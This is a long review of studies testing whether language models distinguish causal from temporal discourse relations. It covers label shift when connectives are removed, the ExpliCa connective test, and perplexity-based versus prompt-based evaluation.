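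Recognizing overlap still matters for causal reading. "Shop sales fell while the council was reviewing its fees" says the fall happened during the review. If a model misreads this as a sequence, "the council reviewed its fees and then sales fell", it becomes easier to suspect that the review caused the fall. Li and Carenini's results don't show whether models go on to infer causation from such misreadings.

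### More reasoning helps, but not always

Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort improved its accuracy in all six frameworks, by between 2 and 10 percentage points. On the English PDTB, accuracy rose from 57.0% to 63.6%. On most corpora, the model went from using about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer to between 600 and 1,100.

Smaller models gained less reliably from reasoning before answering. With reasoning, Qwen3-14B improved from 34.7% to 43.1% on the English PDTB but fell from 50.3% to 39.2% on one of the Spanish corpora. Li and Carenini found that longer reasoning consistently helped with date arithmetic but often made models wordier on other tasks without making them more accurate.

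This difference makes sense because a date problem has steps that a model can write down and check. Deciding whether a second sentence elaborates the first or merely adds to it has no such steps, at least without the annotators' definitions, and a model that has never seen those definitions can't work them out by reasoning for longer.

### What four example dialogues can change

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models gain from seeing annotated examples. It used a Japanese translation of the Minecraft corpus, in which an "architect" tells a "builder" what to build. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, had to identify which earlier turns each new turn was related to and how. It did this with no examples, with one complete annotated dialogue and with four. For comparison,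 the researchers trained Llama-3, an open model with eight billion parameters, on the annotated training dialogues.

The table gives F1 on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Relation | Test items | GPT-5.5, no examples | One dialogue | Four dialogues | Trained Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 1,765 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Narration | 693 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Elaboration | 720 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
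| Continuation | 321 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Contrast | 68 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Explanation | 16 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| All relations, weighted by frequency | | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

Narration is the relation of time order, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.00 on it without examples. The model could probably tell that one instruction follows another. A dialogue that Li and Carenini print from the same corpus suggests a better explanation for the score. The architect says they will build a pair of horseshoes and asks for a square of red bricks. After the builder places the bricks, the architect says "Nice!", then asks the builder to remove the middle one.

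The annotators linked this last request to the announcement about the horseshoes, several turns earlier, as Narration, and linked "Nice!" to the request as Result. Few people would guess either label without reading the guidelines or seeing other dialogues. After four dialogues, GPT-5.5 scored 0.68 on Narration.

Four dialogues are also very little data. The test dialogues contain about 60 scored relations each, so GPT-5.5 was probably given about 240 labelled relations. These closed about four fifths of the overall gap between its score without examples and the trained model's score.

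The scores for Result need careful interpretation because in this corpus the label often links an instruction to the action that carries it out. Recognising that a builder placed bricks because the architect asked for them is much easier than inferring from a news story why sales fell. The F1 scores also don't show which answers GPT-5.5 gave instead of Narration. The model may have labelled some of the missed cases as Result, confusing temporal order with cause, but it may equally have linked the wrong turns or chosen another label.

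The Explanation relation would test whether a model recognises a cause told after its effect, as in "Max fell. John pushed him." The trained model scored 0.00 on Explanation, but there were only 16 test items, and Tomisaki and colleagues attribute the score to the small number of Explanations in its training data. In the board game chats, which have 55 Explanation test items, trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.39 on Explanation and between 0.61 and 0.65 on Result. Causes told after their effects could be harder to recognise, but a difference in how often the two relations occur could explain the gap just as well.

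Translation probably didn't affect the results much. A version of Llama-3 trained on the original English dialogues also scored 0.79 overall.

Adding examples to the prompt doesn't help every model. The older Llama-3.1 improved from 0.24 to 0.32 with one example dialogue but barely changed further with four. A Japanese model based on it fell to 0.09 with four, perhaps because the prompt was longer than the model was set up to handle. Chan and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT's accuracy on DiscoGeM dropped from 20.8% to 2.0% when they added 18 examples, one for each relation. A model that still mislabels relations after seeing examples may therefore be bad at learning from examples rather than at understanding the text.

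### Labelling whole documents

In RST, a model must split a document into clauses, join them step by step into a tree, decide which parts are more central, and label the relation at each join. Gessler and Zeldes (2026), in *Worth Their Weights?*, compared three ways of doing this. They trained encoders, which read a text in both directions and feed a classifier, and generative models, which write the tree out as text. They also prompted very large generative models with annotated examples and the full list of relations.

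The table gives results from the test on 38 *Wall Street Journal* articles, which used 18 relation labels and gave the models the correct clause boundaries. The last column is the second number divided by the first, which shows how often a model labeled the relation correctly when it had found the right stretch of text.

| Model | Correct spans | Correct spans with the right relation | Relation right, given the span |
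|---|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder, 1 billion parameters | 79.5 | 58.1 | 73% |
| Trained Qwen 3.6, 27 billion | 78.3 | 58.6 | 75% |
| Prompted DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion | 41.5 | 27.3 | 66% |
| Prompted Qwen 3.5, 397 billion | 60.9 | 33.6 | 55% |

Much of the gap comes from building the tree. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to produce a valid tree for 9 of the 38 articles, and each of these counted as zero. The difference in labelling is smaller. Among spans they had identified correctly, the prompted Qwen model chose the wrong relation almost half the time and the trained models about a quarter of the time. This comparison is rough because each model found different spans, and the spans a weaker model finds may be easier to label.

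A model's size mattered less than its training and design. With the same amount of training data and one billion parameters each, an encoder scored 56.5 and a generative model 44.4 on the strictest measure, which requires the span, centrality and relation all to be correct. A trained generative model needed around 30 billion parameters to match the encoder on these articles. On GUM, which has 32 finer labels, Gessler and Zeldes found that the best encoder was still slightly ahead.

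### Do low scores mean misunderstanding?

These tests may measure how well a model knows an annotation manual. PDTB annotators worked from a long manual, whereas Li and Carenini's prompt lists 17 labels without defining them. Ju and colleagues warn that even these shared labels may have slightly different uses in different corpora, so they give DeDisCo the name of the corpus each pair comes from. A prompted model also gets that name, but this helps only if the model knows how the corpus was annotated.

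A comparison between two of the studies supports this objection. DeDisCo is a trained version of Qwen3-4B, and Li and Carenini tested Qwen3-4B without that training, both with and without reasoning. The table shows the better of those two scores.

| Corpus | Qwen3-4B, prompted | GPT-5-mini, high | DeDisCo (trained Qwen3-4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minecraft dialogues | 17.4 | 27.1 | 90.0 |
| Board game chats | 15.4 | 47.6 | 77.0 |
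| French texts | 31.5 | 44.4 | 60.1 |
| Basque texts | 23.4 | 42.6 | 50.1 |

Training raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the Minecraft dialogues by more than 70 percentage points. The comparison is not exact, because DeDisCo receives a few extra details about each pair and the prompted models labelled only a sample of the larger corpora. Still, training probably taught the small model how the annotators use their labels, since it is unlikely to have gone from hardly understanding these conversations to understanding them far better than GPT-5-mini.

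DeDisCo's lead also tends to be smaller in languages with less training data. It is 31 points in English, which has about 134,000 training pairs, but only 8 in Basque, which has about 2,500. Italian is an exception, with a lead of 31 points and fewer than 1,000 training pairs. But DeDisCo was trained on all the languages together, so data in other languages may have helped.

In Chan and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT with a plain prompt identified the top-level class of only 39.4% of *explicit* PDTB relations, even though the text contained words such as "because" and "but". Better wording and worked examples raised this to 86.0%. ChatGPT surely already knew what "because" meant, so most of its early failure must have come from the prompt. The same help raised its accuracy on *implicit* relations only from 32.9% to 44.2%. If unfamiliar labels had been the main problem there too, accuracy should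 have improved much more.

Examples may teach implicit relations less well because a pair of sentences without a connective often allows several readings. Chan and colleagues suggest this as one reason examples failed on DiscoGeM. But the contrast is still the best evidence in these studies that ChatGPT had difficulty inferring the relation itself. This may not hold for newer models. GPT-5.5 improved greatly after seeing four dialogues, which shows that a recent model can learn a corpus's labels quickly, although those dialogues contain connectives and follow a regular routine.

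Rewording the labels can also make a model look better than it is. On DiscoGeM, Chan and colleagues replaced abbreviations such as "arg1-as-subst" with plain phrases and added a typical connective for each relation. ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 10.8% to 20.8%, but its macro F1, which counts rare and common relations equally, rose only from 3.5 to 4.2. The gain must have come mostly from a few common relations, and the model was still nearly useless on most of the others.

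Conversely, a trained model can learn the annotators' habits without understanding the text much better. Tomisaki and colleagues tested this by changing the input to their trained models. The models' answers depended mainly on the labels of earlier relations in the dialogue, and much less on what people had said. In Minecraft, an instruction is usually followed by an action and then some kind of approval, so a model that has learned this sequence can often predict the next label. The Japanese word *demo* ("but") had a substantial effect on Contrast, but most of the other connectives and particles they examined made little difference.

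Neither DeDisCo's 90% on the Minecraft dialogues nor GPT-5-mini's 27% is a good measure of understanding. DeDisCo was trained on the corpus and could learn its routines as well as its labels, while GPT-5-mini was only prompted and had no chance to learn either. A fairer test of whether a model can tell cause from sequence would use familiar words, such as "because" and "then", and would count causes mislabeled as sequences separately from sequences mislabeled as causes.

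## What changes when the connective is missing?

Connectives make explicit relations easy to label. A sentence with "because" is nearly always causal, so a program can collect thousands of labelled examples from ordinary text, whereas people have to read and judge every implicit relation. A researcher can then delete "because" from a sentence like "Shop sales fell because the council raised parking fees", keep the label Cause, and train a model on the result, which looks like an annotated implicit relation.

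The shortcut works badly. Models trained this way do well on other examples with the connective deleted but poorly on pairs that never had one. Researchers had noticed this by 2008 and blamed differences in wording between explicit and implicit examples, but they had checked only a few cases by hand. Liu, Wan and Strube (2024), in *What Causes the Failure of Explicit to Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition?*, looked for the cause across whole corpora. They found that deleting a connective often changes the relation itself, so the old label no longer fits the text. They call this label shift:

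Rel(Arg1, connective, Arg2) ≠ Rel(Arg1, Arg2)

### A sequence that turns into a cause

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a savings bank's stock plummeted; "then" management recommended suspending dividend payments. PDTB annotators labelled the relation Asynchronous, which is a temporal label. Without "then", Liu and colleagues read the relation as causal, meaning that the stock fell because of the dividend decision.

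Many readers would infer causation in the opposite direction, that management tried to save cash because the stock fell. "Then" allows that reading but rules out the decision causing the fall, because it puts the fall first. Without "then", the order of events is unstated and both causal readings are possible, though they contradict each other. A model trained on the pair without "then" but with its old label learns that text like this describes only a sequence.

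In another example, company officers decided to sell a business after Japanese competitors had taken a dominant share of the market. If "after" is removed, "because" fits just as well. Removing a connective can change other relations too. In a third example, people backed a bill to help someone, "and" now they are in trouble themselves. The original label is Conjunction, but without "and" the difference between what they hoped for and what they got suggests Contrast.

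To see how common such cases are, Liu and colleagues trained two students to label PDTB relations and gave them 100 random explicit examples with the connectives removed. The students' labels differed from the originals in 37 examples. The original relation was lost completely in 18 of these, with the students choosing a different relation in 15 and finding no relation in 3. In the other 19, it was still one of several possible readings. A few of the 37 labels may have differed even with the connective in place, though annotators seldom disagree about explicit relations.

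### Measuring the shift across a corpus

Liu and colleagues used a classifier instead of students, who can't relabel a whole corpus. They trained RoBERTa, a small encoder model, on argument pairs without connectives. Then they ran it on each pair with and without the connective and counted how often its prediction changed.

Removing the connective changed the answer for about 30% of explicit examples, but for only about 5% of implicit examples, whose connectives had been inserted by PDTB annotators. Other encoders gave similar results. An inserted connective mostly repeats what the two sentences already convey, while one that the writer chose to include often adds information.

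However, the 30% is not a count of relations that changed, because the classifier had learned the original labels from the same stripped examples, including any labels that no longer fitted. The test shows more directly that explicit pairs depend on their connectives far more than implicit pairs do.

Liu and colleagues also wanted a score for each example. A classifier turns its input into a list of numbers, or vector, before choosing a label. They took the vector for a pair with its connective (v₁) and without it (v₂) and measured how closely the two point in the same direction:

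cos(v₁, v₂) = v₁ · v₂ / (|v₁| |v₂|)

A value near 1 means the connective made little difference to the classifier, and a low value suggests label shift. About 30% of the explicit examples in the third version of the PDTB scored below 0.5. Liu and colleagues say that the amount of shift varies between relations but don't rank them, so it is unclear whether temporal examples shift more than causal or concessive ones.

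They compared four possible causes of the shift. The most important was the connective's grammatical type. The shift was larger when the connective was a conjunction, such as "because", "after" or "and", than when it was an adverb, such as "then" or "however". This factor correlated with the similarity score at −0.39 in PDTB 2 and −0.32 in PDTB 3. The shift was also larger when both arguments were in the same sentence and when they were short. Whether the connective was ambiguous, as "since" is, hardly mattered (−0.10 and −0.04).

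Deleting "however" leaves two complete sentences, while deleting "after" leaves two clauses run together, which explains the grammatical result. The score may therefore partly reflect broken grammar. A classifier's output can change sharply when a sentence becomes ungrammatical, even if a human reader would still infer the same relation.

### Repairing the training data

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to filter the training data. They calculated the average similarity score for each relation and dropped every example that scored below its relation's average.

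The second was joint training, in which the model learns two tasks together. It first predicts which connective belongs between the arguments, then predicts the relation from the arguments and the predicted connective. Errors on the connective count half as much as errors on the relation. The model never receives the real connective when it predicts the relation, because it would otherwise learn to rely on a word that is absent from implicit examples.

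The table shows macro F1 (out of 100) on real implicit relations. The PDTB scores are for the four top-level classes, and the GUM scores are for seven RST relations.

| Training | PDTB, version 2 | PDTB, version 3 | GUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit examples, connectives deleted | 41.5 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| With filtering only | 44.4 | 44.5 | 34.8 |
| With joint training only | 45.4 | 46.0 | 34.2 |
| With both | 51.3 | 51.0 | 37.6 |
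| Real implicit examples | 59.7 | 67.2 | 56.8 |

Together, the two remedies closed about half of the gap to training on real implicit examples in the second version of the PDTB, but only about a quarter in the third version and a fifth in GUM. Neither helped much alone. They may work better together because the filter keeps the pairs whose connective is easiest to guess from the text, and those pairs are the best for learning to guess connectives.

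Filtering improved the data. On the third version of the PDTB, the filtered examples gave a score of 44.5, against 40.1 for an equally large random sample of explicit examples. But the same number of real implicit examples gave 64.1. Label shift is therefore a real problem, but most of the gap between explicit and implicit examples in the newer corpus must have other causes or come from shifted examples that the filter missed.

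Liu and colleagues suggest another cause, a difference in how often each relation appears in explicit and implicit data. Among the PDTB's implicit relations, causal labels far outnumber labels for time order, but among its explicit relations the two are almost equally common (about 2,360 causal and 2,110 for one event before another). A model trained on explicit examples with their connectives removed will therefore predict time order much more often than it should on implicit ones.

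### Asking a model to supply the missing word

Researchers can ask a model to supply a connective instead of deleting one themselves, and then translate the model's answer into a label. This should suit language models, because their training data contains "because" and "then" far more often than "Contingency.Cause".

In December 2023, Yung and colleagues had GPT-4 supply missing connectives using DiscoGeM's two-step method. Like DiscoGeM's crowd workers, the model first wrote its own connective, then picked a less ambiguous one from a short list that depended on its first answer.

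GPT-4 got 15.5% of the implicit PDTB relations right with the two-step method, compared with 36.8% when it chose directly from the 14 senses. Always answering "Cause" would have scored 27.8%. The same two steps work well enough with untrained people, so the method itself isn't at fault.

Yung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 learned the labels from its training data. It could name PDTB senses even when the prompt did not list them, so a prompt with the labels let it use what it had learned in a way that a prompt with only connectives didn't. Errors may also have compounded across the two steps, because a wrong connective in the first could leave the right one off the list in the second.

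Other ways of breaking up the task didn't help either. In one, GPT-4 answered a yes-or-no question about each of the 14 senses and then chose among those it had accepted. It rejected the correct sense almost half the time, and its final accuracy was 30.7%. In another, the questions were about content instead of labels, such as which argument describes the earlier event or which gives the reason for the other. This method accepted the correct sense 89% of the time, but only because it accepted more than seven senses per pair on average. Its final accuracy was 37.0%, practically the same as for the single multiple-choice question.

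The results for individual senses are more informative about cause and time order. Yung and colleagues report them for multiple choice and the content questions, but not for connective insertion.

| Corpus and prompt | Cause: precision | Cause: recall | Cause: F1 | Asynchronous: precision | Asynchronous: recall | Asynchronous: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB, multiple choice | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
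| PDTB, content questions | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| DiscoGeM, multiple choice | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| DiscoGeM, content questions | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

Recall divided by precision gives the ratio of the model's uses of a label to the annotators' uses. With multiple choice, GPT-4 used Asynchronous about 2.6 times as often as the PDTB annotators, and Cause about 0.9 times as often. On DiscoGeM, it answered Asynchronous about 245 times and Cause about 210 times, while the readers' most common answer was Asynchronous 100 times and Cause 402 times.

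GPT-4 reported a time order much more often than readers did and missed most of the causal relations they found, which is the opposite of a bias towards causes. Many causal pairs also describe one event after another, so some of its time-order answers may be true but incomplete. The table doesn't show how many, because the extra Asynchronous answers could also have come from pairs with other labels.

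The wording of the PDTB prompt may have contributed. It listed "consequently" and "therefore" as the typical connectives for Cause, which fit a result but not a reason. About half of the implicit causal relations in the PDTB are reasons, for which "because" would be the natural word. For Asynchronous, the prompt listed "before" and "after", which cover both directions. GPT-4 may have rejected Cause for some pairs because neither of the connectives listed for it fit.

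### Connectives in several languages

In DiscoTrack, Bu and colleagues tested newer models directly on connectives. In the explicit task, a model gets a sentence and must mark any connectives or reply that there are none. In the implicit task, it gets two neighbouring stretches of text and must choose, from a list of connectives for the language, the one a person would most naturally put between them. It can also answer that none is suitable.

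The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, released in 2025, with and without worked examples in the prompt. The averages cover nine languages for the explicit task and seven for the implicit one.

| Language | Explicit, no examples | Explicit, with examples | Implicit, no examples | Implicit, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 47.0 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 24.4 |
| German | 60.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 | 24.9 |
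| Turkish | 44.4 | 45.7 | 8.5 | 20.2 |
| Polish | 33.1 | 37.3 | 8.9 | 21.2 |
| Chinese | 33.8 | 39.8 | 12.6 | 39.8 |
| Portuguese | 26.6 | 32.1 | 1.8 | 12.6 |
| Average, all languages | 39.6 | 42.9 | 11.7 | 23.3 |

GPT-5 was no better at supplying English connectives than the much smaller GPT-4o mini, which scored 21.0 without examples and 24.4 with them. Examples doubled GPT-5's average score on the implicit task, mainly because its scores rose sharply in languages other than English. This suggests that GPT-5 struggled partly because it didn't know which connectives each corpus prefers, since a few examples can show a model those preferences but are unlikely to teach it to understand Chinese.

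In the implicit task, a model can also understand the relation without matching the annotators' word, for example by choosing "therefore" where they wrote "so". Two people who tried 30 English examples of each task in the benchmark did better than the models on every task, but their own lowest score was on this one. Bu and colleagues consider the task partly subjective.

The low scores on explicit connectives also don't mean that GPT-5 fails to recognise "because". Annotators count a word as a connective only when it links two statements, which excludes the "and" in "bread and butter", and the model has to apply that rule to every word in the sentence. We can learn little from these scores about how the model handles cause and time order, because Bu and colleagues don't break them down by relation.

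Asking for connectives has one advantage: a model wouldn't lose marks for calling a causal relation an explanation, since "because" fits both. That was GPT-5's most frequent error in a separate labelling test without examples, where it occurred 222 times.

### Does an explicit connective make answers more reliable?

A model can choose the right label or connective without a good understanding of how the events are related. *Discursive Socratic Questioning*, by Miao and colleagues (2024), tests for this with a series of questions about the main events in the two arguments, covering both the relation that holds and one that doesn't. It also checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, a model that answers that the higher fees caused the fall in sales should also answer that the fall resulted from the higher fees.

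The best GPT model tested reached only 41% of the ideal score on the PDTB. Models did better when the text contained an explicit connective. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that writers' connectives often carry information that the arguments lack, but it doesn't show that the models misread the argument pairs without one, because some of those pairs may allow more than one answer.

### When the events themselves are missing

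A text can leave out more than the connective. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) tested models on 292 academic papers, each built around one causal diagram. They removed the diagram and direct references to it, gave the model the remaining text and the number of events in the diagram, and asked it to reconstruct the causal graph. Another language model judged the results. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, had an average F1 of 0.535.

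F1 fell by about half for every model from the most to the least explicit texts. Saklad and colleagues measure a text's explicitness by the share of events in the diagram that it mentions, directly or indirectly, not by whether it uses connectives.

Suppose a diagram shows that higher parking fees reduce the number of visitors, and that fewer visitors reduce sales. A paper containing the sentences "The council raised parking fees. Fewer people visited the town centre. Shop sales fell" would count as fully explicit despite having no connective, because the reader has all three events and only needs to infer the links. A paper containing "Shop sales fell because the council raised parking fees" would count as less explicit despite its connective, because it never mentions the visitors. The reader would have to guess that the diagram includes them.

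The fall in F1 therefore shows that models struggle to recover events that a text doesn't mention, which would be hard for anyone. It doesn't show how well they handle a missing "because" or "then".

Saklad and colleagues argue that inferring causes is still the main difficulty, because giving the models all the event names barely helped. Claude Opus 4.5's F1 rose only from 0.535 to 0.551. But the first score covers both events and links and gives credit for anything the text supports, while the second counts only links that match the diagram. They also report a stricter score for the model without the names, 0.297, which counts only links that match the diagram. The matching methods differ, but on this closer comparison the names nearly doubled the score. Much of the difficulty must lie in working out which events the diagram's author chose.

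Even with the names, the models missed nearly half of the links or more. Some of these misses may reflect the author's choices too. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to find the events itself, the judge found some support for 88% of its links but matched only 33% to the diagram. The model rarely confused cause with effect, as 32% of its links matched the diagram in the right direction and 0.9% in reverse.

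In one case, DeepSeek-R1 did miss causal links that a text describes. The text, a paper on farming in a mountainous part of China, calls land and climate fundamental conditions for agricultural production, and "therefore" uses sunshine, rainfall and arable land to measure a county's natural resources. In the paper's diagram, all three affect grain output. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned rainfall in its reasoning but left rainfall and sunshine out of its graph, and it linked arable land to cash crops instead of grain.

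The causal connective in the passage, "therefore", introduces the researchers' choice of measures. The phrase "fundamental conditions" conveys the claim that land and climate affect harvests. A model that relied only on connectives would detect the researchers' reasoning but miss the claim about harvests.

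## Do models choose "because" or "so" where people choose "then" or "after"?

Models sometimes do, but they also make the opposite mistake, and the balance between the two depends heavily on how researchers ask. The main evidence comes from ExpliCa, a test set that uses four everyday words instead of sense labels such as Contingency.Cause, so a model doesn't need to know an annotation manual to do well.

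### Eight versions of every pair

In *ExpliCa*, Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues (2025) collected 600 pairs of English sentences, with one event in each sentence. In 200 pairs, one event probably caused the other. In another 200, one event only came before the other. The events in the remaining 200 share a topic but have no causal or temporal link. The researchers joined every pair with each of four connectives, in both orders, which gave 4,800 items.

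"So" and "because" signal a cause, while "then" and "after" signal only a time order. "So" and "then" fit events told in the order they happened (iconic order), and "because" and "after" fit events told in reverse. These are the eight versions of a pair that appears as an example in the prompts:

| Version | Meaning |
|---|---|
| James took the phone, so James called Clara. | Taking the phone led to the call. |
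| James took the phone, because James called Clara. | The call led him to take the phone. |
| James took the phone, then James called Clara. | He took the phone first. |
| James took the phone, after James called Clara. | He called first. |
| James called Clara, so James took the phone. | The call led him to take the phone. |
| James called Clara, because James took the phone. | Taking the phone led to the call. |
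| James called Clara, then James took the phone. | He called first. |
| James called Clara, after James took the phone. | He took the phone first. |

The third and the last versions describe the likely order without adding a cause. The sentences repeat "James" because Miliani and colleagues avoided pronouns, which might have hinted at the relation. They also left out verbs such as "cause" and "result", so only the connective signals the link.

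Fifteen native English speakers rated from 1 to 10 how acceptable each version was. For each pair in each order, the connective with the highest average rating became the right answer. If people disliked all four connectives, the pair counted as unrelated. This left 848 ordered pairs with a right answer: 260 for "then", 219 for "because", 205 for "so" and 164 for "after".

Miliani and colleagues checked for two shortcuts that models might use. The first is word association, since the two sentences in a causal pair might contain more closely related words, such as "rain" and "sick", than those in other pairs. They measured these associations in a large web corpus and found no significant difference between the three groups. The second is frequency, since a model might prefer a version because its combination of verbs and connective is common. They counted these combinations in another corpus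 and found no clear trend across the classes. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, was about equally accurate on rare and frequent combinations (0.69 and 0.70). Neither check rules out a general bias toward one connective over another.

### Asking a model, or measuring its surprise

The researchers prompted models with three tasks. In the rating task, a model rated each version from 1 to 10, as people had, and its highest-rated connective counted as its choice. In another, it picked the missing word from a list, and in the third, it replied with the letter of an option. The models did each task both with no examples and with one example per connective.

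Miliani and colleagues also measured perplexity, which shows how surprising a model finds a text. A language model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is about 2.8. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. For each pair in each order, the researchers computed the perplexity of all four versions and took the connective in the version with the lowest perplexity as the model's choice. They could do this only for open models, because OpenAI's interface didn't provide the probabilities they needed.

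They used both methods because a model may have knowledge that its answers don't show. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, point out that a prompt about language also tests the skill of judging sentences. They found that models' answers to such prompts were generally worse than measurements taken directly from the models' probabilities. A wrong answer to a prompt therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

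Perplexity works best for comparing versions of the same sentence. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) found that probabilities are informative when comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning, but are poor at separating grammatical sentences from unrelated ungrammatical ones. The versions of each ExpliCa item differ by only one word, the connective, but changing it can change the meaning considerably, and some connectives are more common than others.

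### Which connectives the models got right

The table gives the share of correct choices, overall and for each connective that people preferred. Gemma (nine billion parameters) and Falcon (seven billion) are open models.

| Model and method | All | So | Then | Because | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ratings with examples | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o, ratings without examples | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
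| GPT-4o, multiple choice with examples | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ratings with examples | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Gemma, ratings without examples | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.90 |
| Gemma, perplexity | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Falcon, ratings without examples | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| Falcon, perplexity | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
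| Five open models, perplexity (average) | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.19 |

No model reached 0.80 overall in any setting. The right answers come from people's average ratings, so people as a group would score 1.00, but an individual reader would disagree with the average on some pairs.

A program that could always identify the earlier event but couldn't tell cause from sequence could answer "then" when the text mentions the earlier event first and "because" when it mentions the later one first. It would score (260 + 219) / 848 = 0.56, so the open models' average of 0.63 is only weak evidence that they can tell the two relations apart. GPT-4o's 0.78 is much better evidence, especially as its accuracy was similar for all four connectives.

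GPT-4o's multiple-choice results look more like the imaginary program's. It did well on "then" and "because" but badly on "so" and "after". It may have recognised the order of events and then defaulted to "then" when they were told forwards and "because" when they were told backwards. In that case, it was treating some causal relations as merely temporal in forward order, and adding a causal link to some merely temporal ones in backward order.

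### Errors in both directions

Miliani and colleagues conclude that models tend to confuse temporal relations with causal ones. GPT-4o's results fit this conclusion, as it more often read a sequence as a cause than the reverse. However, it usually kept the order of events right. Most of its mistakes were in pairs that mention the later event first, where it might choose "because" instead of "after", which adds a causal claim without changing the order.

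The open models don't show a consistent bias towards causes. Gemma's ratings tended to mark causal pairs as temporal, and Falcon rated "after" highest for almost every pair. Yet both models tended to assign the lowest perplexity to the versions with "so".

Ties may explain part of Falcon's result. If a weak model gives all four versions the same rating and the scoring program breaks ties alphabetically, the program will record "after". Even if ties are not the cause, Falcon's accuracy of 0.88 on "after" is weak evidence that it understands time order, because it scored 0.00 on "then".

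The prompt that Miliani and colleagues print for the missing-word task includes "thus" in its list of options but gives "so" as the answer in one of its examples. When given no examples, GPT-4o chose correctly for only 16% of the "so" pairs, compared with 83% of the "because" pairs. The mismatch could account for some of that gap, so these scores are poor evidence that GPT-4o fails to recognize causes.

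### Is iconic order easier?

Open models scored by perplexity did better when the text gave events in the order they happened. They were right more often for "so" than for "because" (0.89 vs. 0.70) and much more often for "then" than for "after" (0.66 vs. 0.19). A bias toward treating the event mentioned first as leading to the second would produce this pattern.

But the very low score for "after" may have more to do with wording. Miliani and colleagues' printed examples have a comma before "after", which is unusual in English, and many writers would use "after he had taken the phone". A model could assign such a sentence a low probability even if it correctly identifies which event came first.

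GPT-4o's ratings with examples show a smaller advantage for iconic order, and in multiple choice it did far better on "because" than on "so". Its difficulty with reversed events therefore depends on the task and the connective. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports lower raw accuracy on reversed pairs in longer narratives for four newer models, including GPT-6-Luna, though the effect depended partly on how the question listed the events.

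### Does perplexity show what a model really knows?

For open models, perplexity nearly always gave higher accuracy than prompting. Miliani and colleagues take this as evidence that the models capture causal and temporal relations better than their answers suggest. To see how size affects the gap, they tested six versions of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The last four columns break down the results for ratings.

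| Parameters (billions) | Perplexity, all | Ratings, all | So | Then | Because | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 7 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 14 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

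The smallest model's ratings were barely better than chance, but its perplexity results were well above chance. As the models grew, their ratings improved steadily while their perplexity results levelled off, and the largest model did better with ratings than with perplexity. Miliani and colleagues suggest that small models already contain part of the relevant knowledge and that size mainly helps models use it. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes a similar argument about other language tasks.

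The plateau could also come from using perplexity as the measure. The largest Qwen model got only 16% of the "after" pairs right by perplexity, but 50% right by its ratings. If the wording of these sentences makes "after" improbable, a model that knows more about events may still give it a low probability.

A study of video captions supports this suspicion. In *From Vision to Language*, Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave models a video and two Italian descriptions, one of them correct. For example, a girl hands over a pizza either right after or before cutting it. On temporal items, Qwen2.5-VL was right 77% of the time when it answered "A" or "B", but only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences. On causal items, where the descriptions named different causes, the two methods gave similar results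 (84% and 81%). Testa and colleagues think the models' preferences for certain time expressions may partly explain the difference.

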